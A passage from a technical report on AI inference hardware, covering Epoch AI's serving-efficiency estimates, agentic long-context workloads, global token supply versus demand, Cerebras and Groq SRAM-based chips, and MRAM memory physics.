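To correct for this, Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. The runs come from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark of real hardware. According to SemiAnalysis's *About InferenceX*, every result links to the script and log of its run, so anyone with the same chips can repeat it. For each run, the model predicted the time to the first token and the time per later token. The best fit included the 65% compute efficiency, the 30% bandwidth efficiency and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step.

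The delay alone limits a user to 200 tokens per second, unless speculative decoding yields several tokens per step. The low bandwidth efficiency also moves the crossover. Dividing the arithmetic times by 0.65 and the data movement times by 0.3 gives about 4,500 users without speculative decoding, or 8,700 with the lower figure for decode arithmetic. If speculative decoding makes decode three times as fast, the crossover falls to about 550. The figure of 870 users therefore applies to ideal hardware and is a poor guide to running a rack.

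Total output is less sensitive. The fitted model gives 400,000 tokens per second for a GB200 rack, down from 640,000. The ratio, 63%, almost exactly matches the compute efficiency, as expected if a large enough batch makes arithmetic the limit. The largest test run used far fewer GPUs than a full rack, so even the fitted figure is an extrapolation. The uncorrected model overestimated the measured speeds fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput.

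### Why long inputs reduce output fortyfold

Epoch AI then scaled the result to all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. If all of them served Kimi K2.6 at 35 or more tokens per second per user, they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second for requests with 8,000 input tokens. The total falls to 6 billion with 25,000 input tokens and to 500 million with 128,000.

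An input of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 8,000 but reduces output by a factor of 40. The arithmetic for the weights grows 16-fold, but the arithmetic for attention grows 256-fold, because there are 16 times as many tokens and each has 16 times as many before it. By the formulas above, prefill rises from 0.9 to about 57 milliseconds per user, while cache reading in decode rises only from 0.5 to 8 milliseconds. A long new input therefore makes serving more compute-bound, and Epoch AI puts the crossover at 130 users for 25,000 tokens.

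According to the same article, long requests, such as those in software engineering, are more deeply memory-bound. This is true of decode alone, and it is relevant to the whole request if the rack has already processed most of the input.

That is usually the case with AI agents. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and calls the model again after each action, and each call includes the whole history so far. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) describe a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays such sessions. More than 95% of the input is already in the system's KV cache. They say that fixed tests with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens don't accurately represent current use. The median lengths in the benchmark's first dataset are about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026).

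For a request of that size, processing the whole input would take about 70 milliseconds of arithmetic on the GB200 rack at peak speed. If 95% of the input is already in the cache, the total arithmetic falls to about 7.5 milliseconds. Reading the 5 GB cache once for each of the 444 output tokens adds 3.9 milliseconds in total. At Epoch AI's fitted efficiencies, the arithmetic takes about 12 milliseconds and the cache reads about 13, so neither faster arithmetic nor faster memory alone would help much.

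Memory capacity then matters too. With the weights loaded, the rack's HBM has room for about 2,600 5 GB caches, including those of agents waiting for a program to finish. If the operator deletes a waiting agent's cache, the rack has to process that agent's whole history again.

WEKA, a storage company, and the cloud provider Nebius tested this on eight B300 GPUs serving 512 coding sessions. Nexithon Technologies reports that 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier work when the caches had to fit in HBM. Keeping older caches on flash drives raised output 3.7-fold with the same GPUs. WEKA has an interest in this result, and the gain would have been smaller with fewer sessions.

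### The H100 and the H200

Comparing the H100 and H200 helps separate the effect of memory from that of arithmetic. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, both contain the same GH100 logic die, but the H200 has six newer HBM stacks instead of five. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 GB and 4.8 TB/s for the H200, which is 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth than the H100, with the same peak arithmetic.

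Alpha One Index's *AI Inference Benchmark Index* lists results from MLPerf, in which companies test their systems under common rules. Running the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, eight H100s processed 84.2 requests per second and eight H200s processed 118.5, or 41% more. If arithmetic had been the limit, the H200s would have been no faster. The test measured maximum throughput, with all the requests available from the start. This allows large batches, which should make arithmetic more likely to be the limit.

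The gain almost matches the increase in bandwidth, which suggests a memory-bound workload. The H200's larger memory may also have contributed, because it has room for more users' caches. In 8-bit format, the weights of Llama 2 70B take up 70 GB. If each GPU holds its own copy, the H100 has 10 of its 80 GB left for caches and the H200 has 71 of its 141 GB. The gain could therefore be larger with other settings. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's article, gives a factor of 1.9 for what seems to be the same comparison. That is more than the extra bandwidth alone can explain, so larger batches or different software would have to account for the rest.

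### The Inference Performance Index

If memory matters this much, FLOP/s is a poor measure of how many users a chip can serve. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's alternative, the Inference Performance Index. It models how much inference each kind of chip can do on a fixed workload, based on the chip's arithmetic speed, memory and connections to other chips. The unit is the GB300-equivalent, the capacity of one GB300 GPU.

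Nexithon Technologies reports that the index gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic workloads. The GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast and its memory bandwidth only 2.4 times as high, so most of the difference must come from other features.

Memory capacity and the size of the rack explain a lot of it. A server with eight H100s that holds its own copy of Kimi K2.6 in 4-bit format has 140 GB of its 640 GB of HBM left for caches. A user with 128,000 tokens of text needs 4.5 GB, so the server has room for 31 users, or about 4 per GPU. A GB300 NVL72 rack has 20.7 TB of HBM and also needs only one copy of the weights, which leaves room for about 4,500 users, or 62 per GPU. With 16 times as many users per GPU, the rack spreads each reading of the weights over far more tokens. Operators can link several H100 servers to share one copy of the weights, but the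 network between the servers is much slower than the links inside a GB300 rack.

The index also compares the GB300 rack with B300 servers, which use the same generation of silicon but connect only eight GPUs at full speed. The rack has 1.9 times the capacity per GPU. When 72 GPUs share the weights of Kimi K2.6, each one reads 7 GB per step, compared with 62.5 GB when eight GPUs share them.

The index is a model, so it is useful to check it against measurements. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* replays real coding sessions that grow to more than 100,000 tokens, and serves earlier turns from the KV cache. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a 20-fold advantage on this benchmark for the GB300 over the H100's generation, which is close to the index's estimate.

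The advantage varies with the speed that users require. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared the two generations using separate GPUs for prefill and decode. According to SemiWiki's summary, the newer racks had up to about 100 times the throughput of a well-configured H100 system at high speeds per user. In tokens per dollar, the advantage ranged from 9.7-fold to 65-fold. A single factor such as 25, even if right for one workload, can therefore be wrong by several times for another.

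### Growth of 4.6 times or 3.4 times per year

Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. In May 2026, Epoch AI had estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold per year. The two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, so the higher figure doesn't show that growth accelerated.

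The May estimate comes from longer trends, in which computing power grew 3.4-fold per year and total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Epoch AI assumed that the slower of the two would determine long-run growth. Those trends include the boom of 2023, when the computing power of newly added chips grew about 6-fold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Since 2024, the computing power added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold per year. The total stock keeps growing faster than the additions for a while, then slows towards the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so the later figure of 2.6 is consistent with this slowdown.

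Under the May method, 2.6-fold growth in computing power would have counted as roughly 2.6-fold growth in inference capacity. The index gives 4.6-fold growth because it also counts the shift to chips that do more inference per FLOP/s, which contributes a further factor of 1.8.

A change in the mix of chips could produce that factor. By the index, the GB300 does 10 times as much agentic work per unit of 8-bit computing power as the H100. Suppose this applies to all GB200 and GB300 racks, and that all other chips are like the H100. The racks made up about 40% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. If their share then rose to 80%, agentic capacity per unit of computing power would rise by a factor of (0.8 × 10 + 0.2) / (0.4 × 10 + 0.6), or 1.8. Completing the shift from 80% to 100% would add only another factor of 1.2. Agentic capacity can therefore keep growing much faster than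 computing power only if each new generation of chips brings another large improvement in memory or connections.

The 4.1-fold growth in memory bandwidth comes from a separate estimate by Epoch AI. The AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined HBM bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, as much as about 120,000 GB200 racks. Epoch AI multiplied the quarterly shipments of each chip by its bandwidth to get this total. The hardest part was separating H100s from H200s, because Nvidia reports their sales together. Epoch AI modelled the H200's share as an S-shaped curve fitted to six pieces of evidence, including news reports of H200 production and inventory.

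Depending on which chip versions are assumed, total bandwidth is 68 to 75 million TB/s and grows 4.0-fold to 4.5-fold a year. The total covers chips shipped, some of which operators may have retired or never installed. It leaves out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras, whose chips keep models in SRAM. For decode, total bandwidth is a better measure of serving capacity than FLOP/s, but it counts a TB/s in an eight-GPU server the same as one in a 72-GPU rack. The index shows that the two are not equal for large models.

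### Is demand outrunning supply?

Epoch AI compared its estimate of supply with several signs of demand. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second. Exponential View, a newsletter, estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Both had been growing about tenfold per year, much faster than supply. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of computing power for large models was likely near, especially for long requests.

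The growth rates support this conclusion better than the current levels do. The supply estimates count only output tokens, while Google's figure very likely includes input tokens and the total for all providers counts tokens processed. Splitting that total into input and output tokens using the same request lengths gives a fairer comparison.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Supply, output tokens per second | All providers, output tokens per second | Share of supply |
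|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 3% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 200 million | 3% |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 40 million | 8% |

Software engineers could need much more. Epoch AI used Meta and Apple as examples of heavy use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which is about a million output tokens per person per day if inputs are 25 times as long as outputs. Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 per day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers worldwide, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If all those daily users matched Meta's average or Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

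That demand is 3% to 67% of the supply at 25,000 input tokens. The upper end treats a spending limit at one company as the typical spending of 14 million people, so it is better read as a ceiling. Epoch AI says the chips would struggle to serve this demand at 128,000 input tokens, where supply is 500 million tokens per second. But if inputs were that long, fewer of Meta's 60 trillion tokens would be output tokens, and the lower estimate would fall to 30 million per second, or 6% of supply.

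If demand grows tenfold per year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold per year. Demand would overtake supply in less than five months if it starts at 67% of supply, but would take more than three years if it starts at 3%. The data are therefore too imprecise to predict the start of a shortage to within a couple of years.

Token counts are also a weak measure of the work involved. If an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the calls contain 2.55 million input tokens in total, but only 100,000 are new. The rest can come from the cache and need little arithmetic. As agents become more common, token totals can therefore grow much faster than the computing power needed to process them. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), an Nvidia blog post, cites OpenRouter data showing that agentic work uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple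 chat request.

The totals also don't show which models processed the tokens. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Some of the growth in tokens probably comes from cheaper, smaller models, which put much less load on a rack than Kimi K2.6 does.

Other weaknesses overstate supply. The estimate counts every GB200 and GB300 as available for serving, although developers also need them for training and experiments. The leading models may also be larger than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger, because it costs 7.5 times as much per output token. However, the estimate also understates supply by leaving out all other chips, which made up about 60% of the world's computing power.

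Anthropic has reduced its users' quotas during peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. This is more direct evidence of scarcity than any of the token counts, but it comes from one fast-growing company at its busiest hours, when demand can exceed that company's capacity even if chips elsewhere are idle.

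## Cerebras and Groq: keeping the model in on-chip memory

Nvidia's GPUs keep a model's weights in HBM and read them into the chip at every decode step. Cerebras and Groq, two American companies founded about a decade ago, designed chips that keep the weights in SRAM instead, next to the arithmetic circuits. These chips can produce thousands of tokens per second for a single user. But SRAM takes up so much silicon that a trillion-parameter model needs a dozen wafer-sized chips or about two thousand ordinary ones.

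### How an SRAM cell works

An SRAM cell stores a bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the loop settles into one of two states and stays there as long as it has power. Each inverter uses two transistors, and two more transistors connect the loop to a pair of wires, called bit lines, when the chip selects the cell's row.

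To read an SRAM cell, the chip charges both bit lines and turns on the two connecting transistors. The cell then pulls one of the lines towards zero, and a sensor detects which one. In DRAM, the only signal is a tiny charge that spreads out along the wire, so the chip has to amplify it and write the bit back. An SRAM cell drives the wire with current from the power supply and keeps its bit during the read, so reading it is faster. Designers can also put a small block of SRAM beside every arithmetic unit, and the chip can read all the blocks at once.

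SRAM takes up more area than DRAM, whose cells each need only one transistor and a capacitor. On Cerebras' current wafer, 44 GB of SRAM takes up about half of the total area of 46,225 mm². That is about 0.066 square micrometres per bit, including the circuits that select and read the cells.

### Why on-chip memory has stopped getting cheaper

SRAM cells used to shrink with each generation of chipmaking, but this has nearly stopped. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that the cells in N3E, TSMC's most common 3 nm process, are no smaller than at 5 nm, and that the same is true at 2 nm. One reason is that the two inverters in a cell have to match closely. Random differences between transistors matter more as transistors get smaller, and a badly matched cell can lose its bit when the chip reads it.

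Cerebras' products show the effect. Its first wafer, at 16 nm, had 18 GB of SRAM. The second, at 7 nm, had 40 GB. The third, at 5 nm, has only 44 GB, although it has about 50% more logic transistors than the second.

A 5 nm wafer from TSMC costs around $20,000. If half of that pays for the SRAM, Cerebras spends about $230 per GB on silicon alone. Newer processes cost more per wafer, so the same memory would be more expensive at 3 or 2 nm. This is one reason people are interested in MRAM, which could fit more bits into the same area.

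### Cerebras' wafer

A chipmaker normally prints many copies of a die on a wafer and cuts them apart. Cerebras gets around the size limit on a single die by printing 84 identical dies, leaving them uncut and running wires across the gaps between them.

A wafer-sized chip always has some defects. Cerebras builds 970,000 small cores on each wafer and uses only 900,000. It also adapts the top layers of wiring for each batch of wafers to route around faulty cores, so nearly every wafer is usable.

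Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOP/s for this chip, but that figure assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros. Xie and colleagues put the dense 16-bit peak at 15.6 PFLOP/s, less than half the 4-bit peak of one Rubin GPU. In August 2026, Cerebras introduced the CS-4, a rack with three wafers of the same design running at twice the clock speed of the CS-3. The faster clock doubles each wafer's bandwidth and peak arithmetic speed, but its memory capacity remains 44 GB.

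The wafer's weakest point is its connection to other chips. The CS-3 has 150 GB/s of bandwidth to other chips, a sixth of what a Blackwell GPU gets from NVLink. The wires between dies only line up if all 84 dies are identical, so Cerebras would have to add connection circuits to every die, including those in the middle, where the circuits would have nothing to connect to. Refilling the wafer's 44 GB of memory from outside takes about 0.3 seconds, while the cores can read all of it in 2 microseconds, so the weights have to stay on the wafer.

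### Groq's LPU and Nvidia's version

Groq's LPU (language processing unit) is a chip of ordinary size. The first generation has 230 MB of SRAM and no HBM. A GPU manages its caches and schedules its tasks while it runs. StorageReview explains that the LPU has no caches and that its compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions, fixes in advance what the chip does in every clock cycle.

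In December 2025, Nvidia made a $20 billion deal for Groq's technology and staff, according to 3DTested (2026). The deal led to the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 new LPUs that Samsung makes on a 4 nm process. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the rack was in full production. Groq still operates as a company and is among the first to deploy the rack.

The table combines figures from Cerebras (2026), Nvidia and the SemiAnalysis reports on Cerebras, with Rubin for comparison.

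| Product | Memory for weights | Bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 (one wafer) | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | 23–25 kW |
| Cerebras CS-4 (three wafers) | 132 GB SRAM | 129,600 TB/s | 125–135 kW |
| First-generation LPU | 0.23 GB SRAM | 80 TB/s | – |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 TB/s | – |
| Groq 3 LPX (256 LPUs) | 128 GB SRAM | 40,000 TB/s | – |
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 288 GB HBM | 19.2 TB/s | 1.8–2.3 kW |

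### How many chips a trillion parameters need

At 4 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB. Holding it in on-chip memory requires 12 Cerebras wafers, about 2,200 first-generation Groq LPUs, or 1,000 Groq 3 LPUs, which fill four LPX racks.

This leaves almost no room for KV caches. Twelve wafers have 528 GB of memory, so 28 GB remain after loading the weights. A user of Kimi K2.6 with 128,000 tokens of text needs a 4.5 GB cache, so the twelve wafers can serve six such users, compared with about 4,500 on a single GB300 rack.

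The slow links between wafers make this worse. Cerebras uses pipeline parallelism because that method needs little communication between wafers, but keeping 12 wafers busy takes at least 12 batches in progress, and six users aren't enough to fill them. Each additional wafer makes room for almost ten more long-context users.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and can handle a million tokens of text. In *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) of SemiAnalysis estimate that it needs at least 20 Cerebras systems, or about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Forty systems would cost over $20 million and use 1 MW.

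### Why the speed is far below what the bandwidth allows

The CS-3 can do 0.74 operations for every byte it reads from SRAM, compared with nearly 300 for an H100 reading from HBM. Decode for one user with 4-bit weights requires 4 operations per byte. Arithmetic therefore limits the CS-3 even with a single user, and sharing the reads across a batch doesn't help.

By this calculation, decode could reach about 15,000 tokens per second for one user. For each token, Kimi K2.6 needs 16 GB of active weights and 64 billion operations. The wafers could read those weights in less than a microsecond and do the arithmetic in about 4 microseconds. Passing the result along 12 wafers, at 5 microseconds each, would add another 60.

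Commercial speeds are much lower. OpenAI serves its model GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). That is 14 times the model's standard speed and works out to about 1,300 microseconds per token. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, so the comparison with Kimi K2.6 is rough. Part of the gap probably arises because the peak bandwidth counts the SRAM of all 900,000 cores at once. A token passes through the layers one after another, so cores that hold other layers, or experts the token doesn't use, contribute nothing at that moment.

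GPUs also fall far short of their bandwidth limit when they serve one user. A GB200 rack could read Kimi K2.6's active weights in 28 microseconds at peak bandwidth, but Epoch AI's fit to real test runs included a fixed delay of 5,000 microseconds per step. Much of the wafer's advantage may therefore come from fewer delays between chips. Bandwidth alone is a poor guide to speed here. Cerebras claims that each CS-4 wafer has 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but it claims only up to 30 times the speed of GPU systems. One wafer has about 31 times the combined bandwidth of the 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack.

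Smaller models run faster. Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens per second per user for the CS-4 on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters. Nvidia reports 3,400 for the Groq 3 LPX on Gemma 4 31B, with inputs of 100,000 tokens. The models differ, so these results don't show which system is faster.

### Measurements on eight accelerators

*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) is the broadest comparison by researchers outside these companies. It compares Cerebras' CS-3, Groq's first LPU and a chip from the start-up SambaNova with Nvidia's A100 and H100 and accelerators from AMD, Intel and Google. Running the small model Llama 3.1 8B for few users at a time, the CS-3 took 23% as long per token as the H100, the LPU 30% and SambaNova's chip 49%.

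The wafer was therefore 4.4 times as fast as an H100, with about 6,000 times the memory bandwidth. The LPU and SambaNova results are less certain, because Golden and colleagues had to use the companies' online services, where other users and network delays can affect the speed. The H100 is also two generations behind Nvidia's newest GPU.

The results for larger models were calculated. On Llama 3.1 70B with 128,000-token inputs, the CS-3 had the best combination of latency and energy for small batches, but GPUs and other chips with DRAM did better as batches grew. The LPU was among the best in decode only under the assumption that sending data between chips took no time.

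Some of the calculations favour Cerebras too much. Golden and colleagues use its advertised 125 PFLOP/s and find that the wafer needs 0.54 times the power of H100s for the same peak arithmetic. With the dense peak, it would need about 4.3 times the power of the H100s. They also report that moving data across the wafer takes over 34,000 times less energy per byte than moving it between H100s. That ratio is doubtful because the paper's formula for energy divides power by time instead of multiplying them.

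An idle CS-3 drew about 18 kW, or 80% of its maximum power, while Nvidia's GPUs drew 20% of theirs when idle. Golden and colleagues estimate that a CS-3 has to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of 32 H100s. A company that buys CS-3s for occasional bursts of fast output would therefore waste a lot of electricity.

They also had trouble with the software. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half, and even then only versions that Groq's engineers had prepared by hand worked.

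### What a fast token costs

Xie and colleagues estimate that a customer could buy five GB300 racks for the price of 24 CS-3 systems. The table uses the specifications above to compare the two purchases.

| | 24 CS-3 systems | Five GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1.06 TB SRAM | 100 TB HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 504,000 TB/s | 2,900 TB/s |
| Dense 16-bit peak | 375 PFLOP/s | 900 PFLOP/s |
| Dense 4-bit peak | – | 5,400 PFLOP/s |
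| Power | about 550 kW | about 500 kW for the GPUs alone |

For the same money, the wafers provide about 175 times the bandwidth but only about a hundredth of the memory. They are worth buying if a few users will pay for speed, but not if the goal is to serve as many users as possible.

In the DeepSeek V4 Pro example, if 40 systems cost $20 million in total, last four years and always serve 256 users at 750 tokens per second each, the hardware costs about $0.80 per million output tokens, before electricity and buildings. This is optimistic, because it assumes constant demand and OpenAI's maximum speed for every user. With a tenth as many users, the cost per token would be ten times as high.

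Customers pay much more than this for fast output. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives a price of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol at standard speed and $30 in Ultrafast mode, rising to $60 in March 2027. OpenAI may serve some of this output on other hardware, so the prices are better evidence of what customers will pay for speed than of what the wafers cost to run.

SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget in April 2026 on a fast mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 2.5 times as fast as the standard mode and cost six times as much. Many of its engineers kept using it after a more capable model came out without a fast mode. One firm's spending is weak evidence about the whole market, but OpenAI's prices suggest that it expects others to pay a similar premium.

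### The dispute over SRAM-only designs

Ma and Patterson conclude that "SRAM-only solutions are insufficient" for large language models. They think relying on SRAM alone was plausible when Cerebras and Groq started, but that models soon outgrew on-chip memory and both companies had to add external DRAM.

Later products support this point. Each CS-3 comes with a separate server that has 6 TB of DDR5 for KV caches, and the LPX rack has 12 TB. Cerebras says its SRAM already scales economically to the largest models, but its *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) also describes plans to stack DRAM on the wafer in a later system, the CS-6. The company expects this to make the hardware for a given model about ten times smaller.

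For a long time, Cerebras served only fairly small models. In May 2026, the largest production model on its public service had 120 billion parameters, and Cerebras had never offered the larger DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2 there. OpenAI's first model on Cerebras hardware, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, was less than a tenth the size of the full GPT-5.3-Codex. Since August, OpenAI has also offered GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, on Cerebras hardware. Large models can therefore run from SRAM if the operator buys enough wafers, but it is unclear whether enough customers will pay for this.

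Large buyers seem to see value in keeping the model in on-chip memory. Besides Nvidia's Groq deal, OpenAI agreed in December 2025 to buy 750 MW of computing capacity from Cerebras by 2028. That agreement accounts for nearly all of Cerebras's $24.6 billion in contracted future revenue. Microsoft followed with a deal in November 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*).

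750 MW could power at most 30,000 CS-3 wafers at 25 kW each. Together they would have 1.3 PB of SRAM, about as much memory as 65 GB300 racks. OpenAI is clearly paying for speed, since it could get that much memory for far less money.

OpenAI also values the chips themselves less than the contract suggests, because part of its return may come from Cerebras' share price. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion and received the right to buy shares at almost no cost, which could give it up to 12% of the company. Its right to some of those shares depends on how much capacity it takes.

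### Splitting the work between chips

Nvidia's purchase is compatible with Ma and Patterson's argument, because Nvidia sells the LPX as an addition to its GPUs. Cerebras is also moving toward pairing its chips with other processors. The simplest way to divide the work is to run prefill on chips with a low cost per operation and decode on chips with fast memory. Cerebras (2026) offers the CS-4 for decode, with AMD's Helios racks or Amazon's Trainium chips for prefill.

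The prefill chips then have to send each user's KV cache to the wafers. If 12 CS-3 wafers each receive their part of a 4.5 GB cache at the same time, the transfer takes about 2.5 milliseconds, which is acceptable for a long answer. AMD expects the combination to deliver up to five times as many tokens per second per watt, but AMD is one of the sellers. The prefill chips do most of the arithmetic, but the caches still take up SRAM on the wafers during decode, so capacity remains short.

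Nvidia addresses that shortage by also splitting decode between GPUs and LPUs. According to daily.dev's summary, the GPUs keep the KV caches in HBM and do the attention step. The LPUs hold the other large weight matrices, including those of the experts, and do the arithmetic for them. The LPUs' SRAM then needs to hold only weights, however long the users' inputs are.

In exchange, data has to go from the GPUs to the LPUs and back in every layer. For a model with 61 layers, like Kimi K2.6, that makes 122 transfers per token. At 1,000 tokens per second, each transfer and the calculation that follows it can together take only about 8 microseconds on average. The connection between the racks therefore needs very low latency.

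Nvidia projects that adding the LPX will raise throughput per megawatt up to 35-fold for trillion-parameter models and revenue per watt up to 10-fold. The revenue projection assumes prices of $45 and $150 per million tokens for the two fastest services, compared with $3 for a service running Kimi K2.5. If competition pushes down the price of fast tokens, the revenue gain will be smaller even if the hardware performs as Nvidia expects.

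Operators also lose flexibility, because they fix the ratio of prefill chips to decode chips when they buy the hardware. Xie and colleagues point out that workloads have already shifted twice. Reasoning models increased decode by writing longer answers, and coding agents then reduced prefill because most of their input was already in the cache. An operator with only GPUs can reassign them as demand changes, but some specialised chips may sit idle.

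## MRAM: magnetic memory as a candidate for AI chips

The SRAM in Cerebras' and Groq's chips leaks current whenever it is switched on, and its cells have almost stopped shrinking. Magnetoresistive random-access memory (MRAM) stores a bit as the direction in which a thin layer is magnetised, which the layer keeps without power. Researchers have proposed using MRAM to replace on-chip SRAM, to do arithmetic within the memory, and to replace some HBM.

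### The magnetic tunnel junction

Each MRAM cell contains a magnetic tunnel junction: two magnetic layers separated by an insulating barrier about a nanometre thick. The magnetisation of one layer is fixed, while that of the other, called the free layer, can point in the same direction (parallel) or the opposite one (antiparallel). More electrons tunnel through the barrier when the layers are parallel, because a magnetic layer has more quantum states available for electrons whose spin matches its magnetisation. The junction's resistance is therefore low in the parallel state and high in the antiparallel state.

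The usual measure of the difference is the tunnel magnetoresistance ratio:

TMR = (R_antiparallel − R_parallel) / R_parallel

*Evaluation of Wafer-Scale SOT-MRAM for Analog Crossbar Array Applications* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured ratio of 150% in junctions the team built with the chipmaker TSMC, so the high resistance was 2.5 times the low one. The two resistances are roughly 740 and 1,850 ohms, calculated from the junctions' size and barrier.

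To read a cell, the chip charges a wire and lets it drain through the junction. The wire drains faster if the resistance is low, and a sensor checks its voltage after a set time. Unlike a DRAM read, this leaves the bit intact. But the two resistances differ only by a factor of 2.5, which is small for a memory cell, so the chip has to wait until the two possible voltages are clearly distinct.

### Two ways of writing

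In spin-transfer torque (STT) MRAM, the write current flows through the junction itself. Electrons that have passed through the fixed layer mostly have the same spin, and they turn the free layer to match. Reversing the current turns the free layer the other way, because the fixed layer then reflects electrons of the opposite spin back into it. A cell needs only one transistor, but every write stresses the junction's thin barrier.

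In spin-orbit torque (SOT) MRAM, the write current flows through a strip of heavy metal, such as tungsten, beneath the free layer. The metal deflects electrons of opposite spin to opposite faces of the strip, and those that gather under the free layer turn its magnetization. The barrier carries only the small read current, so it should last longer. The cell usually needs two transistors, one for reading and one for writing.

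| Memory | Cell area (µm²) | Write time | Energy per bit | Writes before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 0.021 at 3 nm | under 1 ns | 0.5–0.9 pJ | practically unlimited |
| DRAM | about 0.002 | tens of ns | 5.7–6.6 pJ (HBM) | practically unlimited |
| STT-MRAM | about 0.05 at 22 nm | 10 ns or more | a few pJ | from 10⁶ to over 10¹² |
| SOT-MRAM | 0.02–0.033 at 7 nm (designs) | 0.4–10 ns | 0.35–2 pJ | over 10¹² |

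The SRAM and HBM energies come from *LLMET* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and cover a whole access, including the wires. The MRAM energies are for the cell alone, so the comparison understates MRAM's energy use. The STT row gives typical values, which vary a lot with how long the product has to keep its data.

Claims about the efficiency of spin-orbit writing also vary. Liu and colleagues cite up to 10 times better energy efficiency than STT. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC tandem builds exotic new MRAM-based memory with radically lower latency* reports a company figure of one-hundredth of STT's power.

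### Retention against write current

Heat constantly disturbs the free layer and sometimes flips it. About once per nanosecond, the disturbance amounts to an attempt to cross the energy barrier between the two directions. An attempt succeeds with probability exp(−Δ), where Δ is the height of the barrier divided by the thermal energy k_B × T. On average, a cell therefore keeps its bit for

retention ≈ 1 ns × exp(Δ)

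| Δ | Average retention of one cell |
|---|---|
| 60 | 3.6 billion years |
| 40 | 7.5 years |
| 30 | 3 hours |
| 20 | half a second |

These averages are too optimistic for a real memory, which has millions of cells and fails if too many of them flip. Xiang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *SOT-MRAM Bitcell Scaling with BEOL Read Selectors*, allow one flipped bit in a million. The required barrier is then

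Δ = ln(retention / 1 ns) + ln(1,000,000)

The second term adds about 14. Chips also run hot, and Δ falls as the temperature rises. Keeping data for 10 seconds at 80 °C takes a Δ of 36.9, which corresponds to 43.7 at room temperature. Keeping it for ten years at 80 °C takes a room-temperature Δ of 64.2. Cutting the retention time from ten years to 10 seconds therefore lowers the required barrier by about a third.

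That matters because a higher barrier also makes deliberate writing harder. For spin-orbit cells, Xiang and colleagues use a formula in which

write current ∝ (Δ × w × d) / (θ × D²) × √(1 + (πτ_D/τ)²)

Here w and d are the width and thickness of the metal strip, D is the diameter of the junction, and the spin-Hall angle θ measures how well the metal separates spins. The last factor raises the required current when the pulse length τ is short compared with the magnet's response time τ_D.

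The formula gives a current of about 295 microamperes for long pulses in cells built by the Belgian research institute imec. A narrower strip and a better metal would reduce this to 184 microamperes for cells that retain data for ten years, or 125 for cells that retain it for 10 seconds. The transistors in the proposed cells can supply 115 to 159 microamperes, which is too little for ten-year retention but enough for 10 seconds in most cases. The calculation assumes a spin-Hall angle of 0.3 for the better metal. Liu and colleagues report 0.6 for their tungsten layer, which would halve the current if the layer had the same angle in imec's cells.

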